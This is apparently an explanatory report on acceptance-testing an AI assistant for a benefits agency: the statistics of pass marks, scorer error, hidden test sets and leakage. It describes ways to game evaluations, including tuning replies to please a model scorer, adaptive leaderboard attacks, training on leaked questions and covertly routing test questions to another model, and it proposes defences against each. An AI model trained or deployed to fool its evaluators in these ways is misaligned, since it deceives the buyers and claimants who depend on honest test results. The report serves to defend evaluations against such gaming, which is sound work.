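| 1,000 | 20 | 56% | over 99% |
| 2,000 | 29 | 4.2% | 98% |

With 1,000 questions, the agency can allow at most 12 errors if it wants to keep the buyer's risk under 5%, since allowing 13 raises it to 6.4%. The vendor's risk is then 21%. Allowing 15 errors cuts the vendor's risk to 5%, but an assistant with a 2% error rate would pass 15% of the time. Moving the pass mark lowers one risk and raises the other, so the agency can lower both only by asking more questions. With 2,000 questions, the vendor's risk falls to about 2%. The agency could share the cost of the extra marking with the bidders, who gain most from it.

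The number of questions depends heavily on the gap between the two error rates. *Using OC curves to balance cost and risk*, a paper on acceptance testing, warns that ignoring this gap gives a flawed picture of the risk. If the agency wanted an assistant with a true error rate of 1.5%, rather than 1%, to pass about 80% of the time, it would need about 4,500 questions and could allow 74 errors.

The pass mark of 12 errors in 1,000, or 1.2%, is stricter than the contract's 2% because the vendor should have to prove that its assistant meets the requirement. Vendors will object to the gap, but they can improve or withdraw a doubtful assistant, whereas claimants cannot choose a different one. If the agency instead failed an assistant only when the test gave strong evidence that its true error rate was above 2%, it would allow 28 errors, and an assistant with a true rate of 3% would pass about 40%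 of the time. The agency should publish both the 2% requirement and the pass mark of 12 in 1,000, so that bidders know how good their product has to be.

The share of passing assistants that are bad also depends on who bids, so a buyer's risk of 3.8% does not mean that 3.8% of them will be bad. If half the bidders' assistants have a true rate of 1% and half have 2%, about 4.5% of those that pass will have the 2% rate. If nine in ten have the 2% rate, that share rises to about 30%, so an agency that expects weak bids needs a stricter test.

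The same arithmetic applies to the group limits. With 200 questions from Polish speakers and a limit of 4% wrong, the agency can allow three errors, but an assistant with a true error rate of 2% in that group passes only 43% of the time. With four such groups, it passes all of them about 3% of the time if the results are independent. With 1,000 questions and 29 errors allowed in each group, it passes all four about 92% of the time. If the agency cannot afford 4,000 extra questions, it should have fewer groups or accept a higher buyer's risk in each.

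### Retries and the best of many versions

These figures assume that each vendor takes the test once. An assistant at the 2% limit has a 3.8% chance of passing the 1,000-question test on a single attempt, but about a 17% chance of passing at least once in five independent attempts (1 − (1 − 0.0376)⁵).

Retests also help good assistants that failed by chance, so the agency can allow them, but it should set the number of attempts before the first test and allow fewer errors in each to compensate. If it offers two attempts on fresh questions and allows 11 errors in each, an assistant with a 2% error rate has a 4.0% chance of passing and one with a 1% error rate has a 91% chance. Compared with a single attempt that allows 12 errors, the buyer's risk rises only from 3.8% to 4.0%, while the vendor's risk falls from 21% to 9%, though the second attempt can require up to 1,000 extra questions. The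 contract then has to limit the vendor to the agreed number of attempts.

A vendor gets the same advantage by testing many versions and submitting the one that scores best. Singh and colleagues traced 27 unreleased models on Chatbot Arena to Meta. If a vendor tested 27 equally good versions, the best result would on average be about two standard errors better than the true rate. With 1,000 questions and a true error rate of 2%, one standard error is 0.44 percentage points, so the best-scoring version would make about 12 errors instead of 20. The chance that at least one of the 27 passes is about 64%. Versions of one model tend to fail on the same questions, so the real advantage would usually be smaller.

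The vendor can choose among its versions without harming the agency if it chooses with one set of questions and the evaluator tests with another. NAAIMES calls failing to separate the two sets "one of the most common and consequential mistakes" when evaluators tune prompts and settings. As a starting point, it suggests using 70–80% of the questions for tuning and 20–30% for the final result, but adds that the absolute numbers usually matter more, as they do for the agency. If the agency kept only 250 of 1,000 questions for the final test, it could allow only one error, and an assistant with a 1% error rate would pass 29% of the time. The agency should reserve all 1,000 for the final test and let bidders practise on others.

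### Questions that are not independent

If one claimant sends ten messages about the same housing claim, an assistant that misreads the claim may get all ten wrong. Those ten messages tell the agency less than ten messages from different people. Survey statisticians measure the loss with Kish's design effect, which *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values in language models, applies to AI tests:

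design effect = 1 + ρ(m − 1)

Here m is the average number of questions in a related group, or cluster, and ρ is the correlation between results in the same cluster. With 1,000 questions from 100 claimants, ten each, and a correlation of 0.1, the design effect is 1.9. The test then gives about as much information as 526 independent questions, and an assistant with a true error rate of 2% has about a 10% chance of making 12 or fewer errors, compared with 3.8% if all 1,000 questions were independent.

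Larger clusters increase the margin of error much more. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) gives a margin of 4.3 percentage points with ten texts from each person and 9.3 points with fifty, for 400 texts in total, a correlation of 0.1 and an accuracy of 90%. The agency should take one message from each claimant, which is easy to do from its log. Some dependence will remain because many claimants ask about the same rule, and the agency can estimate how much from a pilot.

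Repeating each question is another way to make a test look larger than it is. A language model may answer the same question differently each time, so NAAIMES recommends several trials per question to reduce the noise. But 1,000 questions asked three times each should not be counted as 3,000 questions. *evalci* (2026), which introduces a software library for these calculations, reports that standard errors can be more than three times as large as those usually published once repeated questions are accounted for. A standard error three times as large means the test provides only a ninth as much information.

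The agency also has to say how the three replies combine into one result. Suppose an assistant gets 1% of replies wrong, at random. Its measured error rate will be about 3% if any wrong reply fails the question, but about 0.03% if the majority decides. The agency should use the average across all replies, which is 1% here, because a claimant usually asks once and acts on the reply.

### Errors by the scorer

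So far the scorer has been perfect. The agency's clause has two trained judges mark every reply, but with thousands of replies it may be tempted to use a language model. Let e be the true share of wrong replies, s the share of wrong replies that the scorer rejects, and f the share of correct replies that it rejects by mistake. The share it rejects overall, r, is then

r = s·e + f·(1 − e)

and solving for e gives

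e = (r − f) / (s − f)

Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978, and epidemiologists use it to estimate how common a disease is from the results of an imperfect test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to language models that mark other models' answers.

Suppose the scorer catches only half of the wrong replies (s = 0.5) and rejects one correct reply in 1,000 (f = 0.001). If it rejects 16 of 1,000 replies, the apparent error rate is 1.6%. The corrected rate is (0.016 − 0.001) / (0.5 − 0.001), or 3.0%, so an assistant that seemed under the limit is well over it. The bias can also hurt the vendor. A scorer that catches 80% of wrong replies but rejects 1% of correct ones would give an error rate of 2.6% for an assistant whose true rate is 2%.

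The agency has to estimate s and f by having people mark some of the same replies, and those estimates are uncertain too. Lee and colleagues give a confidence interval that includes this uncertainty. If the agency had checked the first scorer on 100 wrong replies and 1,000 correct ones, the interval around the corrected 3.0% would run from about 1.4% to 5.1%, which is too wide to decide whether the assistant meets a 2% limit.

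When errors are rare, the estimated error rate depends heavily on f. If the scorer wrongly rejected 1% of correct replies instead of 0.1%, the same 16 rejections would imply a true error rate of 1.2%, not 3.0%. To show that f is below 1%, the agency would need to run the scorer on 299 correct replies and see it reject none. NAAIMES recommends checking a model scorer against human judgements on a representative sample, but at a 2% error rate a representative sample of 200 replies contains about four wrong ones, too few to estimate s well. The agency would have to collect wrong replies deliberately, for instance from weaker assistants.

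Using other assistants' replies assumes that the scorer treats every assistant's replies alike. Lee and colleagues show that the correction still works on a different mix of replies if the scorer's verdicts depend only on whether a reply is correct. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) found cases where the verdicts also depended on which model wrote the reply. He measured how well a scorer separates right from wrong replies by s − f, which is 1 for a perfect scorer and 0 for a useless one. On biology questions, one scorer's s − f was 0.38 on one model's replies and 0.09 on another's. Using one calibration for two models could even make the better model appear worse, with high apparent confidence.

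A vendor can also game this by training its assistant to write in a style the scorer rates highly, which lowers s for that vendor's replies only. The agency therefore needs to calibrate the scorer separately on each bidder's replies. With a 2% limit and 1,000 replies, the agency would do better to keep its human judges for the acceptance test and use the model scorer for practice rounds. Human judges also make mistakes, but a third judge settles their disagreements.

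### Harms too rare to count

The zero-failure rule becomes impractical for very rare harms. Kalra and Paddock applied it to self-driving cars, using the American rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles as the benchmark. To show with 95% confidence that its cars do no worse, a company would have to drive them 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years to cover that distance. To estimate the death rate to within 20%, the company would need to observe about 96 deaths. At the benchmark rate, that would take the same fleet 8.8 billion miles and 400 years.

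Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, had reached a similar conclusion at NASA. They considered a system allowed a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission. Even with 10,000 copies running at once, the expected wait for the first failure is 114 years. They also argued that finding and fixing faults could not prove a system this reliable. In one experiment, a program failed on 98% of inputs after the first repair and on 0.08% after the sixth, but each remaining fault was rarer and took longer to find. They projected that finding the last fault that mattered would take about 340,000 years.

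Butler and Finelli allow one exception, for systems that receive inputs slowly in service but that engineers can test quickly. A system that receives one input a day, tested at ten inputs a second, would need only 1.32 years of testing. The benefits assistant seems to fit, because a computer can send it a year's messages in hours. But Butler and Finelli note that someone must also check whether each output is correct. Suppose the agency wants serious errors, such as telling someone to close a valid claim, in fewer than one in 100,000 replies. It needs to test 299,572 random messages and find no serious error in the replies. If two judges each take a minute per reply, the marking takes about 10,000 hours. A model scorer would be faster, but if it misses half of the serious errors, a test in which it finds none supports only a limit of two in 100,000.

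### What to require instead

The agency can concentrate the test on the messages where serious errors are likely. Suppose its log shows that one message in 1,000 asks about ending a claim. If the assistant handles 299 random messages of that kind without a serious error, the agency can be 95% confident that the serious error rate on them is below 1%, and so that serious errors on this topic affect fewer than one in 100,000 of all replies. Showing the same thing with random messages on all topics would take about 300,000 cases. The smaller test doesn't cover errors on other topics, such as telling someone who asks about parking permits to close a claim. It also assumes that the share of messages about ending a claim stays the same.

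Weighting errors by severity also directs effort towards the serious ones. If a minor error adds one point and a serious one adds 100, an assistant with 12 minor errors scores 12, while one with two minor errors and one serious error scores 102. A plain count of errors would favour the second assistant. NAAIMES similarly suggests using worst-case statistics instead of averages for assessing risk. The weights are a judgement about harm, though, and the score gives little information about serious errors that are too rare to appear in the sample.

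The agency can also pay people to search for serious errors, using other models to generate difficult messages. One confirmed failure shows that the fault exists, and the agency can refuse the assistant until the vendor fixes it. A search that finds nothing does not establish a failure rate, because the searchers did not draw their messages at random and may have lacked skill. The agency can check their skill by planting 20 known faults in a copy of the assistant and counting how many they find. Even if they find 18, the real faults may be harder to find than the planted ones.

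If testing cannot bound the error rate tightly enough, the agency can limit how many messages the assistant handles and what it is allowed to do. After 2,995 random messages without a serious error, the agency can be 95% confident that the rate is below 0.1%. If it then opens the assistant to only 10,000 messages, it should expect at most about ten serious errors, and it can use the results to decide whether to expand. It can also forbid the assistant to close claims itself and require an adviser to confirm the claimant's request, though this provides no protection if the adviser approves every request. These limits reduce the harm from errors but do not show that the assistant is reliable.

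If an assistant makes a serious error in one reply in 1,000, and a second model that checks each reply misses one error in 100, multiplying the two rates gives one serious error getting through in every 100,000 replies. That figure is correct only if the checker's 1% miss rate holds for the errors this assistant makes. Butler and Finelli describe an experiment by Knight and Leveson, who had programmers write 27 versions of the same program and ran them on a million inputs. The versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Two language models trained on much the same text may likewise misread the same benefit rule, so the agency should test the assistant and its checker together and apply the pass mark to the replies that get through.

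## Building a hidden test and limiting its reuse

A pass mark of 12 errors in 1,000 questions protects claimants only if neither the vendor nor its model has seen the questions. The agency can publish almost everything else, even the marking guide and the share of questions on each benefit.

### Practice, official and reserve sets

Bidders also need practice prompts. AILuminate, a chatbot safety benchmark from the industry body MLCommons, shows how to provide them without revealing the test. It measures how often a chatbot gives an unacceptable reply to prompts about 12 kinds of hazard, such as violent crime, privacy and specialist advice. MLCommons paid three suppliers to write new prompts, then drew a practice set and an official set at random from the same pool, with 12,000 prompts in each (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, *AILuminate*, 2025). Vendors can request the practice set, a tenth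 of which is public. MLCommons keeps the official set confidential and bases its published grades on it.

Because of the random draw, the practice result is a fair forecast of the official one. If a system does much worse on the official prompts, the most likely cause is that its vendor fitted it too closely to the practice prompts. A buyer who wrote the official prompts separately could not draw that conclusion, because the new prompts might be harder.

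MLCommons also holds reserve prompts, which it can rotate into the official set and use to check for overfitting, where a system does better on the cases its developers have used than on new ones. Vendors learn something about the official test whenever one of their systems takes it, so only prompts that no model has answered give a clean comparison.

The scorer is also secret, because a vendor with a copy could run it on every reply and block any it would reject. The system would then get a perfect score without being perfectly safe. The agency can publish its marking guide with less risk, because its judges are people and the guide describes what claimants need.

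Rules can prevent some kinds of gaming that keeping the test secret cannot. Under AILuminate's rules, vendors may not tune a system to refuse whole topics, and the system they advertise must have the same weights, instructions and safety features as the one tested. Even an accidental violation can lead to a permanent ban. MLCommons' *AILuminate Messaging Guidelines* also forbid vendors to publish unofficial results, including practice scores.

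MLCommons' *Continuous Prompt Stewardship* (2026) sets out a plan to replace prompts when measurements show that they no longer separate better systems from worse ones, or that nearly every system passes. After each change, MLCommons will check the balance of hazards, difficulty and language, and commission new prompts to fill the gaps. A buyer that skips this check can mistake a change in the test for a change in the product. Suppose the assistant gets 5% of housing questions wrong and 1.25% of the rest. If housing makes up 20% of the test, the overall error rate is 2%. If careless replacement cuts housing to 10%, the rate falls to about 1.6% even though the assistant has not changed.

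There is some evidence that this design lasts longer than the usual one. MLCommons reports that BenchRisk, an independent scheme for rating benchmarks, gave 26 of them a median longevity score of 5 out of 100, while AILuminate scored 75. However, AILuminate's designers had previously answered a similar questionnaire about their benchmark, so the high score may partly reflect preparation.

### A pool for the benefits assistant

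Suppose the agency receives 60,000 messages a year. It draws 6,000 at random, at most one from each claimant, and its advisers prepare them as the draft clause requires. Some messages would identify the claimant no matter what the advisers removed. These are often long and complicated, so the advisers should change the identifying facts where they can instead of discarding the message. If they still have to drop a sixth of the messages, 5,000 remain, and the agency divides these at random.

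| Set | Questions | Who sees them | Use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practice | 1,000 | Everyone, with model answers | Bidders measure and improve their assistants |
| Official | 1,000 | The evaluator | First attempt, with 12 errors allowed |
| Retest | 1,000 | The evaluator | Second attempt, if the contract allows one |
| Reserve | 2,000 | One custodian, and no model | Replacements and later checks |

If the agency allows a second attempt, it should lower the limit to 11 errors in each. All bidders answer the same official questions in the same week, so that none gets an easier draw, and the agency then retires the set. The reserve is enough for two more tests of the same size. The agency should add at least 1,000 questions from each new year's log, because claimants' problems and the right answers change. An old question about a weekly payment, for example, needs a new model answer every time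 the benefit rate rises.

Questions from small groups add to these totals, and the agency would run out of questions on rare topics first. If one message in 1,000 asks about ending a claim, a year's log contains about 60 such messages, but a clean test of that topic needs 299. The agency would need five years of messages for one test and ten for a test and a retest. It could instead ask advisers to write questions based on cases they remember. A vendor could not find these questions in any log, but they would not be a random sample of what claimants ask. They could therefore reveal serious errors but not establish how often those errors occur.

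Some official questions will closely resemble practice ones, because many claimants ask the same thing. The agency should remove exact copies but keep similar questions, since claimants will ask them when the assistant is in service and learning to answer them is useful.

### How a hidden test wears out

A hidden test loses value even if nobody leaks a question, because every reported result reveals something about the questions. Suppose a vendor submits two versions of its assistant that make errors independently, each with a true error rate of 2% on every topic. The evaluator reports each version's errors separately for 20 topics, with 50 questions per topic. The vendor then builds a third version that sends each topic to whichever of the two did better on it. On the same 1,000 questions, the third version will make about 10 errors on average, which meets the pass mark of 12, but claimants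 will still get wrong answers to 2% of their questions. If the evaluator had reported only totals, the best the vendor could have done was choose the version with fewer errors, which would make 17 or 18 on average.

*The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) showed how far a participant could take this on Kaggle, a site that hosts machine-learning competitions. Competitors there submit predicted labels for a set of cases, and a public leaderboard reports each submission's score on some of them. A competitor who knows nothing about the task can submit random guesses, keep those that score above 50%, and take a majority vote among them on each case. With 4,000 yes-or-no labels behind the leaderboard, the guesses kept match about 2,025 labels on average. The surplus of 25 is luck, but it adds up when the guesses are combined. After 1,000 submissions, the majority vote would match about 61% of the leaderboard's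 labels and still only 50% of any others.

The guessing attack differs from submitting many versions at once because it is adaptive, meaning that the vendor uses earlier results to choose the next version. If a vendor fixes all its versions in advance, the largest likely error in their scores grows roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of versions. Going from 10 versions to 1,000 increases it by a factor of about 1.7. With the guessing attack, the inflation grows with the square root of the number of submissions, so the same change increases it tenfold.

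An evaluator can make a hidden test safer to reuse by reporting less about the results. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) prove a simple version of this in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*. If everything a vendor has learned from the test fits into k bits, there are at most 2ᵏ different versions it might submit next. The chance that the test misjudges the next version is then at most 2ᵏ times the chance for a version fixed in advance.

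The rule is a strong reason to report only "pass" or "fail". A vendor stops once it passes, so one that is still trying has only been told "fail" and could have written all its later versions before it began. An assistant at the 2% limit has a 3.8% chance of passing one test, so its chance of passing at least once in five attempts on the same questions is at most 5 × 3.8%, or 19%, close to the 17% it would have on fresh questions. If the evaluator instead reported the number of errors, and about 30 numbers were plausible, the vendor might respond with any of 30 second versions. The bound on the second attempt alone would then be 30 × 3.8%, which is over 100% and so guarantees nothing. A real vendor is unlikely to exploit the number as well as this worst case allows, but the agency gains little from reporting it to a bidder that has a practice set.

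This argument covers only what vendors learn from results. If the model runs on the vendor's servers, each question also passes through them, which is a good reason to use fresh questions for the retest anyway.

### The reusable holdout and the Ladder

Sometimes a vendor needs more than a verdict, for instance during a long development contract. Dwork and colleagues designed a procedure called Thresholdout for such cases. It needs two sets of cases, one the developer can use freely and one it cannot see (the holdout). For the agency these would be the practice set and a hidden set, and the procedure would run as follows:

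1. The vendor submits a version, and the evaluator measures its error rate on both sets.
2. The evaluator compares the gap between the two rates with a threshold, after adding a little random noise to the threshold.
3. If the gap is smaller, the evaluator reports the practice rate. The vendor learns only that the two sets roughly agree.
4. If the gap is larger, the evaluator reports the hidden rate with some noise added, and deducts one from a fixed budget.
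5. When the budget reaches zero, the evaluator stops answering and retires the set.

With a threshold of 4 percentage points, if a version gets 3% of the practice questions and 5% of the hidden ones wrong, the vendor would usually be told 3%. If the rates were 1% and 9%, the vendor would be told a figure near 9%, and the query would use up part of the budget. The noise comes from differential privacy, a method of publishing statistics about a group without revealing much about any member, and it stops the vendor from learning much about any one question. A vendor that fits its system honestly can ask almost without limit, since the budget falls only when the practice result is misleading.

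Dwork and colleagues tested Thresholdout on data with nothing to learn. They gave each of 20,000 cases 10,000 random attributes and a label chosen by coin toss, and put half the cases in the holdout. An analyst who checked attributes against the ordinary holdout and combined the best 500 got a classifier with over 63% reported accuracy, although no classifier could really do better than 50%. With Thresholdout, the reported accuracy stayed close to the truth. When the researchers made 20 attributes slightly informative, the analyst could still find a good classifier using Thresholdout.

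The method is too coarse for a pass mark of 2%, though. The experiment's threshold of 4 points is twice the agency's error limit, and the mathematical guarantee needs far more data than the experiment used. The simpler of the paper's two formulas requires about 100 million questions to report ten results to within one percentage point, with 95% confidence and a budget of one. Dwork and colleagues say that the values in their proof are not meant for direct use.

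Blum and Hardt's Ladder is easier to run. It reports a vendor's best score so far and updates that score only when a new version beats it by more than a set margin. For example, the evaluator could set the margin at half a percentage point and round scores to the nearest half point.

| Version | Error rate on the hidden questions | Rate the Ladder reports |
|---|---|---|
| A | 2.6% | 2.5% |
| B | 2.4% | 2.5% |
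| C | 2.7% | 2.5% |
| D | 1.9% | 2.0% |
| E | 1.8% | 2.0% |

An ordinary leaderboard would have shown the vendor that B was better than A and C was worse. On 1,000 questions, those are differences of two and three errors, and a vendor that kept every such apparent improvement would be selecting for luck. The Ladder does not report differences this small. An error rate can fall by half a point only a few times before it reaches zero, so the vendor receives little information however often it submits. The worst-case error therefore grows only as the cube root of the logarithm of the number of submissions.

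Blum and Hardt also give a variant that sets its own margin from the spread of the differences between two versions' results. If two versions of the assistant get different results on 20 of 1,000 questions, the margin is about 4.5 errors, so a new version would have to make at least five fewer errors to register. When they applied this variant to 1,785 real submissions from a Kaggle competition on photo quality, the ranking hardly changed. Little overfitting had occurred there anyway, which suggests that ordinary competitors do not exploit a leaderboard as hard as the attack does, though a vendor with a contract at stake may try harder.

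The guarantee assumes that each participant has one account. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) finds that the number of test cases needed grows in proportion to the number of accounts a participant holds. Bidders that belong to the same group or share results should therefore count as one participant.

### Rationing in practice

NIST limits the number of attempts instead of adding noise. It tests face recognition software on images that developers never see. In *FRTE Face In Video Evaluation (FIVE) 2024* (2024), for example, developers fit their software to a published interface, check it with a validation package and send an encrypted copy for NIST to run. In the main continuing tests, a developer may send one submission every four months. NIST's *Frequently Asked Questions* gives one reason for this limit: "To limit the rate at which developers can tune to the test data".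 Another is to save NIST's computing time.

A four-month wait between submissions slows tuning but does not end it, since a developer could still make 30 submissions in ten years. Developers do come back, and Biometric Update's *Iris ID debuts in NIST FRTE 1:1, ROC impresses with updated algorithm* mentions half a dozen returning in a single update. Large image sets keep the effect of repeated submissions tolerable. If score inflation grows with the square root of the ratio of submissions to test cases, 30 submissions inflate scores about 32 times as much on a test of 1,000 questions as on a test of a million images. The agency should not copy NIST's practice of publishing detailed results unless its own test pool is comparably large.

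The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) faces the same problem with software that helps radiologists find disease in medical images. Images with a confirmed diagnosis are expensive to collect, so companies want to use them again when they update a product. The FDA's guidance on computer-assisted detection devices, first issued in 2012, allows this under conditions:

- The company draws test cases at random from a larger collection that grows over time.
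- It retires images from outdated equipment.
- It sets a small fixed limit on how often it uses each case.
- It keeps the cases away from the people who develop the software, who may see only summary results.
- It logs every use of the data.

Under the FDA's arrangement, unlike NIST's, the company holds the test, so the test's protection depends on an internal barrier that the regulator has to take largely on trust, though an inspector can at least check the log.

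The fixed limit suits the agency better than MLCommons' plan to retire prompts when there is evidence of decline. MLCommons can compare many systems on 12,000 prompts, but the agency might have only three bidders. If one bidder made 10 errors on the official 1,000 questions and 20 on a fresh 1,000, chance could plausibly explain the difference. The agency might buy the wrong assistant before it had enough evidence to show that the test was no longer reliable.

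### How much to tell the vendor

The agency has so far told bidders which topics the test will cover. Whether it should disclose more or less depends on what they will do with the information. *Speeding, Terrorism, and Teaching to the Test* (Lazear 2006) analyses this choice by comparing exams with speed traps. If the police announce where they are, drivers slow down there and speed everywhere else. When the locations are secret, drivers slow down everywhere if the risk of a fine is large enough to worry them, and nowhere if it is not.

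Suppose the benefit rules cover 100 topics and the agency can test 20. A vendor loses £10,000 for each tested topic that its assistant handles badly. If the agency announces the 20 topics, the vendor prepares them as long as each costs less than £10,000, and ignores the other 80. If the agency keeps them secret, each topic has a one in five chance of being in the test, so the expected loss from neglecting it is £2,000. The result depends on the cost of preparing a topic:

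| Cost of preparing a topic | Topics prepared if announced | Topics prepared if secret |
|---|---|---|
| Below £2,000 | 20 | 100 |
| £2,000 to £10,000 | 20 | 0 |
| Above £10,000 | 0 | 0 |

Lazear concludes that announcing the test is better when learning is hard and checks are rare, because some preparation is better than none. Secrecy is better when learning is easy, checks are frequent or the penalty is high. The agency's case mostly favours secrecy, because a language model that can search the benefit rules is easy to extend to another topic, and a bidder that fails loses the whole contract. The exception is a topic that is hard to get right and too serious to leave to chance, such as ending a claim. The agency should announce that it will always test this topic but hide the questions, which is a middle option between Lazear's two.

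A buyer could also hide how much each quality counts. *Gaming and Strategic Opacity in Incentive Provision* (Florian Ederer, Richard Holden and Margaret Meyer, 2018) studies an agent with two tasks who knows better than the buyer which is easier for them. Suppose a vendor has 100 hours to divide between accuracy and clarity, and an hour yields 1.1 points of accuracy or 1 point of clarity. If the buyer pays £500 a point for either, the vendor earns £55,000 by working only on accuracy and £52,500 by dividing its time equally, so it neglects clarity. The buyer could correct this by paying more for clarity if it knew the vendor's strengths, but a vendor with the opposite strengths would then neglect accuracy.

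Suppose the agency announces that a coin toss after the work is done will decide which quality it pays for, at £1,000 a point. A vendor that worked only on accuracy would receive £110,000 or nothing. One that divided its time would receive £55,000 or £50,000. The averages are the same as before, but a vendor that dislikes risk will give up £2,500 on average to avoid an even chance of nothing, so it works on both. Truong, Wang and colleagues report in *Public AI Benchmarks Are Broken, But Are Private Benchmarks the Answer?* that announced randomness of this kind can beat the best transparent scheme if the vendor knows its own strengths better than the buyer does and is averse to risk.

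Both conditions matter. A large company that bids for hundreds of contracts can average out the coin tosses, so it will still work only on accuracy. A small company will charge more for bearing the risk. It would be cheaper for the agency to publish separate pass marks for accuracy and clarity and refuse any assistant that misses either. Secret weights make more sense for a leaderboard or bonus that adds several scores into one.

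### What outsiders cannot check

The obvious objection to a hidden test is that outsiders cannot check its quality. OpenAI was able to show that many of SWE-bench Verified's problems were faulty because it could read the problems, the tests and the models' attempts. If 1% of the agency's model answers were out of date, a perfect assistant would be marked wrong ten times, and its vendor could not show that those answers were right. A charity could not check whether the test contained enough questions from disabled claimants, or whether the judges had marked blunt but correct replies as wrong. There is already a legal dispute over undisclosed government benchmarks.

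Truong and colleagues reply that a buyer should hide a test's content and publish its design. They base this on the SAT, the American university entrance exam. Its questions stay confidential, but the College Board publishes the test's specifications and studies of how well scores predict students' later grades. The agency could similarly publish the mix of topics and claimant groups, how closely its judges agree and, after a year, whether the assistant's test results matched its record in service. Outsiders could then judge the test as a whole, but this would not help a bidder that had lost because of three bad questions, so the agency also needs an independent reviewer who can read the questions under a duty of confidentiality.

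Secrecy can also let a test drift away from what users need. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (Dave, Truong and colleagues, 2026) simulated a market with six AI companies, 51 groups of users and 13 benchmarks. Each product had six abilities, such as reasoning and knowledge, which each benchmark weighted differently. The researchers measured the gap between a product's published score and the satisfaction of the users whose needs most resembled the benchmark. In ten runs where language models made the companies' decisions, switching every benchmark from public to private narrowed the gap on ten benchmarks. In every run, it widened the gap on the other three, which tested instruction following, clinical reasoning and legal reasoning.

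This happened because the simulation gave the hidden tests slightly different weights from the public ones. In the clinical benchmark, this moved credit from knowledge, where the simulated companies were weak, to reasoning, where they were strong. Scores rose, but the simulated patients and doctors were no better served. When the hidden tests kept the public weights, the pattern disappeared, and each benchmark's gap widened in 40–70% of runs.

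The simulation is weak evidence about real tests, and Dave and colleagues present it as a source of hypotheses. They chose the benchmarks' weights by hand, calculated satisfaction from a formula, and did not examine whether any real hidden test differs from its public version in this way. When they added a test of specialist knowledge to the opening set of benchmarks, the clinical and legal gaps never widened in the runs that used simple decision rules. The mechanism is still plausible enough to justify the simple precaution of drawing the practice and official questions at random from one pool. A buyer who writes the hidden questions separately runs the risk that the simulation describes.

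### Sealing the test, then publishing it

Cruz and Aji propose an "LLM Olympiad" in which the tasks stay secret only until the systems have been tested. The organisers publish the rules, the time and tool limits, and the scoring policy in advance. They collect tasks from outside contributors, who may not enter a model in the same round, and seal the tasks. Vendors then commit to a fixed version of their system before any task is revealed. One team runs every submission with the same software, and afterwards the organisers release the tasks, the scoring code and the test software for anyone to check.

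Before the test, the organisers publish a hash of the encrypted file of sealed tasks, so that anyone can recalculate it later and check that the file has not changed. A hash is a short string calculated from a file, and changing a single character of the file changes the string. A matching hash proves that the file is the same, but not that the questions were fair or that no one had leaked them. If the organisers find a scoring mistake, they have to disclose it, correct it and rerun every submission, so that they cannot fix only the errors that hurt one vendor.

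Freezing the submission gives stronger protection when the vendor hands over the model, because the organisers then know what they are running. If the model stays on the vendor's servers, the vendor can promise not to change it, but the organisers cannot see whether the vendor sends difficult questions to a different model. Cruz and Aji suggest reporting the two kinds of result separately and repeating a few questions to look for inconsistent answers.

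The proposal is a position paper, and nobody has yet run such an event. The event would also hide the types of task, which is reasonable for a contest of general ability but wrong for a purchase, because a vendor needs to know that the test will be about benefits to build a good benefits assistant.

The rest would work well for the agency. It could publish the hash of the official set with the invitation to bid, freeze each assistant before testing, and release the questions, replies and verdicts after any retest. Losing bidders could then check every error counted against them, and the released questions would become the practice set for the next purchase. The agency would use up 1,000 questions a round this way, but it can easily replace them from its log. It should keep its questions about ending a claim sealed and let the independent reviewer check them instead, because they take years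 to collect and a message about an unusual case may identify the claimant even after an adviser has edited it.

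## Testing a vendor's model without showing the vendor the test

Most commercial language models run on the vendor's own computers, so even a question the agency has kept secret reaches the vendor as readable text when the evaluator asks it. If the vendor keeps a copy, it can train the next version of the model on the question, deliberately or by accident.

In ChatGPT's first year, researchers gave away many test questions by typing them into its website. *Leak, Cheat, Repeat* (Balloccu, Schmidtová and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 212 papers that had tested OpenAI's models. In 90 of them, researchers had used the website, where OpenAI's terms let it train on whatever users typed unless they opted out. They exposed about 4.7 million examples from 263 datasets, some with the correct answers. OpenAI's developer interface, which opened in March 2023, had terms that ruled out such training, but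 some researchers kept using the website until September, often because it was free. OpenAI was allowed to train on the exposed examples, but outsiders do not know how many it used.

A vendor that wanted to remove leaked test questions from its training data would struggle to find them. Evaluators add instructions to the questions, shorten them or insert deliberate mistakes, so the text no longer matches the published version. The instructions may also make the leaked questions more useful for training, because they tell the model what to do with each question.

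### Whom each side has to trust

An evaluator can limit the leak in four ways, each of which requires the buyer and the vendor to trust different people.

| Method | Who can read the questions | What the buyer must trust | What the vendor must trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vendor's interface, with a promise not to keep the questions | Evaluator and vendor | The vendor's honesty and care | Almost nothing new |
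| Questions mixed into ordinary traffic | Evaluator and vendor, but the vendor does not know which messages are tests | That the vendor cannot pick them out | That the evaluator asks fair questions |
| Evaluator runs a copy of the model | Evaluator | That the copy is the model on sale | The evaluator's security |
| Secure enclave | Evaluator | The chip maker, the host and any code nobody could inspect | The same |

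A vendor's promise not to keep the test prompts, usually called a no-retention or zero-logging term, costs almost nothing. Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026) write in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*, Google DeepMind's announcement of two pilots, that such terms and contracts have long kept outside evaluators' prompts confidential. *Prompting Techniques for Secure Code Generation* (2024) relied on OpenAI's terms to report no risk of this kind of leak through the developer interface. That conclusion assumes the vendor never makes a mistake, but an engineer might save a day's traffic to investigate a fault, and a colleague might later add the file to the training data.

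If a vendor trained its model on the test questions, the buyer would probably never find out. Evaluators can ask a model to recite the questions, but Balloccu and colleagues point out that this detects only near-complete memorisation, and that some vendors block replies that closely match their training data.

The damage from a leak depends on whether the buyer will reuse the questions. The agency uses its official questions only once, so a copy made during the test is of little use to the vendor. The vendor could still react during the test, for example by fixing the model's answers on topics that come up in the first hundred questions. If the evaluator sends all 1,000 within an hour, the vendor has little time to react.

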